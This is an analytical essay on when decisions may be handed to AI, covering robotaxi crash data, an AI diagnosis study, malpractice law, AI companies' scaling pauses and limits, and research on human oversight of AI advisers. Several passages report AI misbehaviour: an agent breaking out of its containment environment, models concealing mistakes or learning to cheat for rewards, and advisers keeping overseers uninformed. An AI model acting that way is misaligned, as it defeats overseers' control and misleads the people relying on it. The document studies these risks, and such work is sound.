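Waymo's own, larger comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This is company data, but it uses legally required crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbags went off. Their airbags work even when the car is empty, so the lack of passengers to injure on some trips probably doesn't explain most of the benefit.

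Those 841 crashes are the best argument for a performance threshold. If the estimate is right, most of them would have happened under a law that reserved driving for people however well machines drove. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could cancel the benefit by adding traffic. At Waymo's rate, though, more than five driverless miles would have to replace each human mile before injuries rose. The concern is more serious where people take a robotaxi instead of a bus, since each of those trips adds a car journey.

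A single driver has little influence, but replacing a whole fleet of drivers with software could still reduce human influence. Lorry drivers have sometimes forced governments to negotiate by striking, and software would not stop work unless its owner told it to.

### From crash data to a permit

No American law requires driverless cars to outperform human drivers before they go on the road. Federal standards cover the vehicle, and manufacturers themselves certify that it complies. The federal road safety agency can investigate afterwards and require recalls. States control access to their roads. California has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. To get a permit to serve the public, a manufacturer had to certify that, based on its own tests, it was satisfied the cars were safe.

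Waymo likewise approves each new version of its software through a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that no unreasonable risk remains. The crash statistics serve as a check once the cars are on the road. A regulator could use them to decide whether a company should keep its permit, but companies have to report only their crashes, not their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The data for 2021–2024 included 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, but without Cruise's mileage Teoh and colleagues could not tell whether its crash rate was high. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the reporting system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

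California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a single crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her along the road. Part of the state's reason was its claim that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and federal regulators later penalised the company for failing to report it fully. The suspension was reasonable, since a regulator that depends on a company's reports has to be able to trust them, but it was not based on whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

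Britain put a safety threshold into law with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, and it is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful and competent people drive.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

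Medicine does not yet have comparable evidence from real patients, but machines have made large gains in tests. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose and debate diagnoses. The system and human doctors worked through the same kind of simulated case. Both could question the patient and order tests, each with an estimated cost, before giving a final diagnosis.

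Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the hardest cases, 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right 22% of the time without reference material and 36% of the time with textbooks and internet search, according to the Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical cases from emergency department records, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. It also ordered fewer tests, and Microsoft estimated its costs at a third to a half of the comparison's.

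The doctors were generalists. A hospital would pass the hardest cases to specialists or a team, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, and the study tested neither. The result therefore supports replacing or assisting a generalist who works alone, but is much weaker evidence for doing so in a hospital with a full staff. The gap was smaller but still large in the emergency cases, which are a fairer comparison because generalists see such patients every day.

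Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget things, lie about their drinking, or mention the important symptom only as they are leaving. A doctor has to notice that someone looks ill before deciding what to ask. A journal's difficult cases all involve a disease, so they can't show how often a system would wrongly diagnose disease in healthy people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

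Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That hospital also supplied the emergency records used in the simulation, so a good result there should be repeated elsewhere before anyone relies on it. But if the threshold required perfect evidence, patients could be misdiagnosed in the meantime. If even half of the difference on ordinary emergency cases held up in practice, about one patient in six would get a correct diagnosis that a doctor alone would have missed.

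### How permission becomes a duty

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law could require doctors to delegate diagnosis to AI without any new legislation. This could happen even where a legislature has allowed delegation and expects it to remain optional.

Doctors must pay compensation if they harm a patient by failing to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable changes with the available tools. In a well-known American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Froomkin and colleagues expected the same reasoning to apply to diagnosis. Once a machine is demonstrably better and affordable, a doctor who doesn't use it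 and misses a cancer has a weak defence.

The next step is for doctors to go from consulting the machine to obeying it. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the machine in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. If the doctor always overruled it, 40 patients would get a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor always followed it, 60 would. But if juries excuse doctors who followed the machine and blame those who wrongly overruled it, overruling it exposes the doctor to 40 lawsuits and following it to none. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits would then follow the machine, even though 20 more patients would be misdiagnosed.

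Eventually hospitals would have little reason to pay for a human diagnosis in addition to the machine's, and fewer doctors would learn to make one. Machine diagnoses would fill medical records and become training data for later machines, which doctors would find hard to audit. Without a group of practised human diagnosticians, nobody could rerun the comparison that had justified the handover. Froomkin and colleagues therefore proposed changing malpractice law to require meaningful participation by doctors. This would in effect combine a performance threshold with a fixed rule against full delegation, and it would need some safeguard against doctors approving diagnoses without really reviewing them.

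The last step is weaker than the others. People can check many diagnoses against a biopsy, an operation or what happens to the patient later, and they can compare one machine with another. Similarly, people can judge automatic lifts without lift attendants to compare them with. The loss of human diagnosticians matters more where the correct diagnosis never becomes clear, as with some psychiatric conditions, or where a new disease appears and the machine has no relevant data. It also matters if the machine has to be switched off.

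The law has not yet gone as far as Froomkin and colleagues predicted. American courts have decided few cases about medical AI, and no well-known ruling has found a doctor negligent for failing to use it. Courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so a duty to use AI would probably arise only after many doctors had adopted it. The evidence is better that doctors face pressure to follow AI when it is used. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with about 56% if there was no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too.

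Legislators have mostly focused on the makers of these systems. A European directive treats software as a product, which makes its producer liable for defects, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Britain's 2024 act moves responsibility for how an approved car drives itself from the person in the driver's seat to the company behind it. Rules like these should make people less afraid to use a machine, but they don't punish anyone for refusing to.

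Insurers could create an obligation to delegate sooner than judges, by charging more for human work, but they have not agreed on how to treat AI. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of accidents before its members price automated miles differently. The insurer Lemonade already does so. In January 2026 it announced that Tesla owners in Arizona would pay about half as much per mile while the car's driver-assistance system was on. In the same month, standard exclusions for harm caused by generative AI became available to insurers of American businesses, which makes it riskier for firms to delegate. If discounts like Lemonade's spread, many people could give up driving because of the price, even though no legislature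 had decided that they should.

### What a threshold has to specify

The evidence from cars and clinics suggests five things that a sound threshold should settle in advance.

One thing a threshold should specify is the exact task, including the conditions and the version of the system. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets in cities with little snow, so it can't justify a permit for a motorway in a blizzard. It also combines many versions of the software, because the record of any single version would be too short to prove much. In medicine, passing a test of diagnosis doesn't show that a system can choose a treatment.

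A regulator also has to choose the comparison group. The doctors in Microsoft's study scored 14 percentage points higher when they could look things up, and specialists might have scored even higher. The human drivers in the IIHS study included drunk and distracted ones, a standard that Streetsblog (2026), a news site about street safety, considers much too low. GHSA, the association of American state highway safety officials, makes the opposite complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, saying that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both have a point. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether a fleet reduces injuries today, but a careful driver is a better one for deciding how good the fleet should become.

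Rare failures need a separate limit, because an average can hide them. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes, and a fleet half as dangerous would have had about three. That difference is too small to rule out luck, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test its effect on deaths. Similarly, if a diagnostic system made a fatal mistake in one case in a thousand, a test of 304 cases would miss the problem about three times in four. Regulators may have to approve a machine before they know how often it causes rare disasters, in which case they should limit how many people it can affect at first.

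The people who measure performance should not depend on the company that gains from a good result. Waymo publishes more than the law requires, and outsiders can check its figures against federal crash reports, but it could stop disclosing its mileage if the results got worse. Microsoft designed both its system and the test, but it plans to release the test's code, which should let other researchers repeat the work. A regulator could make mileage reports compulsory and keep some medical cases secret so that no developer could train on them.

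Finally, a threshold should specify how permission ends. A rule could suspend a fleet automatically if its injury rate rose above the human rate over a set distance, or if the company concealed a crash. California could stop Cruise overnight because San Francisco still had plenty of human drivers. A hospital could not switch off its diagnostic machine so easily if it no longer had doctors able to make the diagnosis, even if the rule required it. To keep that option, it would have to keep some doctors in regular practice, and the cost would be harder to justify each year the machine did well.

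## AI companies' limits on AI doing AI research

The companies that supply AI systems to hospitals and taxi firms also delegate part of their own work to similar systems. Models at the leading AI companies write code, run experiments and help train their successors. So far, the companies have set the main limits on this work themselves, while competing with one another.

### When AI builds its successor

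Recursive self-improvement means using AI to improve the next generation of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who describes it as a spectrum from chores that models have done for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors this way but may be able to soon.

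METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

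Faster progress leaves people less time to check each model. Suppose testers need eight weeks to examine a model and a new one appears every 24 weeks. If progress speeds up fourfold, a new model appears every six weeks, before the testers have finished examining the last one. That partly tested model has also helped to build the new one. If it tends to conceal its mistakes, it could pass that tendency on through the code or training data it produces.

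A bad decision to delegate AI research could affect every system the company sells afterwards, whereas the harm from wrongly delegating parole decisions falls on the prisoners whose cases the machine decides. A performance threshold offers little protection, because a model may outperform every human researcher well before people can tell what it has put into its successor.

### A promise to pause

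In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

This rule was conditional, but it depended on the company's safeguards rather than the AI's skill. It should have been easier to keep than a flat ban, because Anthropic could go on building better models as long as its safety work kept pace.

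Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise to pause on 24 February. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider it had done so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Time magazine reported that a pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders concluding both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry and provides for risk reports and outside reviews of those reports.

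A commenter on the forum LessWrong later illustrated this kind of reasoning with invented numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% when a rival does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. That follows from the numbers, but any company can believe it has the same advantage over its rivals, and if all of them do, none will stop.

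Critics replied that a promise means little if a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety promises. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The critics have the stronger argument, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would require a sacrifice. In the policy's favour, GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the policy had some effect as an example before Anthropic weakened it.

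The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never announced a pause under it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that conditional rules survive competition better than fixed ones, because it is a single case and no leading AI company seems to have tried a fixed ban on AI doing AI research for comparison. The lack of an outside authority may also matter more than the rule's form. Nobody could penalise Anthropic for rewriting its own policy, whereas a Hasidic school can expel a child whose parents break its rules. According to its list of versions, Anthropic made three further revisions by the end of May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July.

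### The restraints of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but said he had become convinced that companies needed to slow down. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety work.

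Amodei gave a reason much like the one in the abandoned promise, that Anthropic's safeguards fell short of what the next model required. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading. Amodei also thinks restraint helps with hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that leading by example requires a company to race towards superintelligence, which makes others race too.

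Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. Another commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and those evaluators could presumably find out.

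The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The delay holds up one pretraining run while other research continues, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research during those six weeks. If that help would have made research a hypothetical 5% faster, the loss would be 5% of 42 days, or about two days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

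Anthropic's other restraint is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The prohibition is modest because it is temporary, but it is still fixed, since no test result can shorten it. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

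Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used a different milestone, superintelligence, but their results were in the same direction.

| Restraint | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
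| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

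All these figures depend on one model and are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the waits fall well short of what Amodei wants. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about four months. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would spend the wait using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

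The wait could also be easy to get around. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make five small improvements in a row and argue that none was significant. Even so, Lifland welcomes the 14-day version, partly because it lets a company practise before longer waits become necessary.

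### A shared limit and how to measure it

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants the government to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves too. That would hold every company to much the same rule that Anthropic had stopped imposing on itself. The ten-firm model helps explain why a company might want this, since a firm that would lose by refraining alone can still gain if everyone refrains.

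On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models because one of its agents had broken out of the closed environment meant to contain it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

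Under OpenAI's proposal, a high score would stop the company from going further until it had proved its safeguards, which reverses the usual performance threshold. The post suggests that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but it doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

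OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each word, the model assigns a probability, p, to the word that actually comes next. Over N words, perplexity is the N-th root of (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 10% scores 10, and one that gives 25% scores 4, so lower is better.

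But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, so a company could obey a limit on it while its models kept improving. Better tools or more computing time per answer can make a model far more useful without making it any better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity. This could undermine the limit's safety purpose, because models trained this way may also learn to cheat to get rewards.

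Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did. Perplexity could still show whether one model is ahead of another, which is enough for companies to stop at an agreed score, but someone would have to choose that score on other grounds.

### Slowing down without breaking antitrust law

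American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would make buildings unsafe. AI companies that agreed to delay better models for safety might have to make a similar argument.

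Rivals may lawfully reach the same view separately. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Public approval is not in itself an agreement, but a joint timetable for releasing models would be. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

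There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements among AI companies to slow down, because the leader keeps its lead if everyone slows equally. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

A statute would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. It could also supply the inspectors and penalties that OpenAI's proposal lacks. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer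 than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

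## Keeping authority over an adviser that knows more

Slowing AI research would give people more time to check each system, but they would still have to decide what to do with advice from systems that know more than they do. If a law reserves a decision for a person, that person can comply by signing whatever the system recommends. An economic model from the 1990s explains why even a conscientious person might do this.

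### Why an uninformed boss follows the adviser

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate choosing among several projects. The boss has formal authority, so she can always overrule the subordinate. Real authority depends on what each of them knows. Both investigate, and each learns either how every project would turn out or nothing. If the boss learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, the boss follows his recommendation, because some projects would turn out badly and she can't tell which.

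Suppose a boss learns the facts with probability 0.6 and the subordinate advising her learns them with probability 0.7, independently. The boss makes her own choice in 60% of cases. In another 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, only the subordinate knows the facts and the boss follows the advice. In the remaining 12%, neither knows and they do nothing. If the adviser is instead an advanced AI system and the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.99, the boss follows its advice in 0.95 × 0.99 = 94% of cases and makes her own choice in only 5%, although her legal right to decide is unchanged.

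Whether this hurts the person depends on how closely the two parties' interests align. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the adviser and the boss have the same favourite project. Suppose the boss gains 1 from her favourite project and 0 from a different project favoured by the adviser. Leaving aside the effort of investigating, she can expect 0.6 + 0.28α with the first adviser and 0.05 + 0.94α with the second. If α is 0.9, she gets 0.85 with the first and 0.90 with the second, so she benefits from losing most of her control. If α is 0.5, she gets 0.74 with the first and 0.52 with the second. The second adviser is better for her only if α is above about 0.83, and an uninformed person may find it hard to tell whether α is that high.

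A better adviser also gives the boss less reason to investigate. Her gain from learning the facts is 1 − αe, where e is the probability that the adviser knows them. With α at 0.9, it falls from 0.37 when e is 0.7 to 0.11 when e is 0.99. Some of the drop from 0.6 to 0.05 could therefore be her own sensible response to better advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters seem to have behaved this way. Those with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with deliberately imperfect AI.

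In their model, Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. They note that if it might, she could withhold approval until the subordinate produced verifiable evidence that ruled out the harmful projects. People could do the same with AI if they could check the evidence. Aghion and Tirole also treat knowledge as all or nothing, whereas real people usually know part of the truth. And one of their main arguments for delegating, that subordinates work harder when nobody can overrule them, seems weak when the subordinate is software.

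An adviser with its own aims may also prefer to keep the boss uninformed. In the model, a subordinate who already knows a great deal expects to get its own way, so it gains from helping the boss investigate only if her favourite project suits it almost as well as its own. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this to AI, pointing out that designers need to consider a system's incentive to share the information a person needs to use an off switch. But an AI system can gain real authority without hidden aims. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), it can do so by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off.

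### Why overrides come under attack

People who do overrule a good adviser can make decisions less accurate. Suppose the adviser errs in 5 of 100 cases, and a person overrides it in 10, fixing 2 errors and replacing 8 correct answers with wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. Anyone judged on accuracy will want to remove the power to override, and a hospital that keeps it may lose patients to one that doesn't.

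The person in this example overrode 40% of the wrong answers and only about 8% of the right ones, so she is not choosing at random. But overrides at the same rates do more harm as the adviser improves. They would raise a weaker adviser's accuracy from 70% to about 76%, but lower a stronger adviser's from 99% to about 91%.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure because it counts every error equally. If the 2 errors would have killed patients and the 8 spoiled answers only led to an extra test, most people would keep the override. The override might also be valuable on the rare day when somebody had tampered with the system, a benefit that would not show up in an ordinary month's results.

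### Teams of people and AI

Experiments broadly support the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper compared different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

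When the AI alone was better than people alone, human-AI teams did worse than the AI (g = −0.54), but when people were better, the teams beat both (g = 0.46). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same researchers' experiment with bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

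Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022–23 are included. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Even so, two almost separate sets of experiments agree, which makes an average loss fairly likely.

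People seem to do better when they can question the adviser. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. Their scores rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o, enough to beat the model working alone, and by 16 points with a small Llama model that was worse at the questions than they were. In a second dataset, 1,621 people either worked alone or received fixed advice with an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those who received advice did worse than those who worked alone. GPT-4o and the Llama model are now old, and people might add much less to a conversation with a system that is nearly always right.

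*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a similar contrast in medicine. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But in a trial of 50 doctors diagnosing written cases, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's tentative explanation is that a doctor can quickly check a marked spot on a scan, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

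Even experts tend to follow wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group's accuracy was 82% when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, and no patient depended on the answers.

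### Do people lose the skill to decide?

People can check or replace an adviser only if they still know how to do the work. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked for skill loss at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

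In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) advises caution about Budzyń and colleagues' findings. The patients in the two periods differed, and Budzyń and colleagues may not have adjusted for every difference. They also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

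A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% after AI was withdrawn, which was no different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also described the results of another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring.

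The Norwegian trial is stronger evidence, because it was planned in advance and compared each doctor with their own earlier record. But it was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In both countries, doctors using AI still handled the instrument and watched the screen, so neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing a task for years, which is the greater danger if a machine takes it over completely.

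### Handing over personal decisions

People also hand over decisions in their private lives, where no law requires them to decide for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI to look for ones that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

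The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked Claude to judge their partners or sent unchanged the messages it drafted. A few regretted it, including one who wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

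In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. AI companies that compete for satisfied users may therefore have little incentive to discourage this kind of dependence. The share of risky conversations in that sample also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people who leave ratings may have changed.

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. They also cover only one company's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues add that following advice is not disempowering in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. But their results suggest that some people willingly give up decisions about values, and many proposals for human control would reserve those decisions for humans.

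### People choose the goals and AI the means

One proposal is that people should choose the goals and leave the means to AI. This lets them keep most of the benefit of the AI's skill. It fails when the AI's choice of means also decides an issue that people had not considered.

Suppose a council tells an AI system to reduce the average wait for an ambulance. Of every 1,000 calls, 900 come from the town, where people wait 10 minutes, and 100 come from villages, where they wait 15. The system moves an ambulance into town. This cuts the wait in town to 8 minutes but raises it to 25 in the villages. The average falls from 10.5 minutes to 9.7, so the system achieves the goal, but the council never decided that villagers should wait longer. The council could set a maximum wait for villages, but it would have to think of every such limit in advance.

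Researchers have tested this remedy only indirectly. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found just three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. The average gain was small and could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) found that teams with some division of labour did better, but other features of those experiments might explain the difference. Dividing a task also differs from separating goals from means.

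### Judging first and hearing rival advisers

A person can instead record a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, so that the advice doesn't shape their first view. This gives them some practice at deciding, and leaves a record of how often the two disagreed and which was right. But it saves no labour, because somebody has to work through every case. An employer could reduce the work by requiring it for only a random tenth of cases. The method fails if people write down a quick guess and then switch to the AI's answer.

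In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this remedy directly, as one of three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. Taken together, the three methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Riedl and Weidmann's participants also answered alone first, but the study was not designed to test whether that order caused their gains.

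Rival advisers could help people who know too little to judge alone. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a 1999 theory by Dewatripont and Tirole in which advocates present selective information, but competition between them limits the damage. Suppose two AI systems each err in 5 of 100 cases. If they never err on the same case, they disagree in 10, and a person can concentrate on those. If they share 4 of their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same data, they disagree in only 2 cases and nobody notices the 4 shared mistakes. This approach also requires paying for a second system, preferably from a different company.

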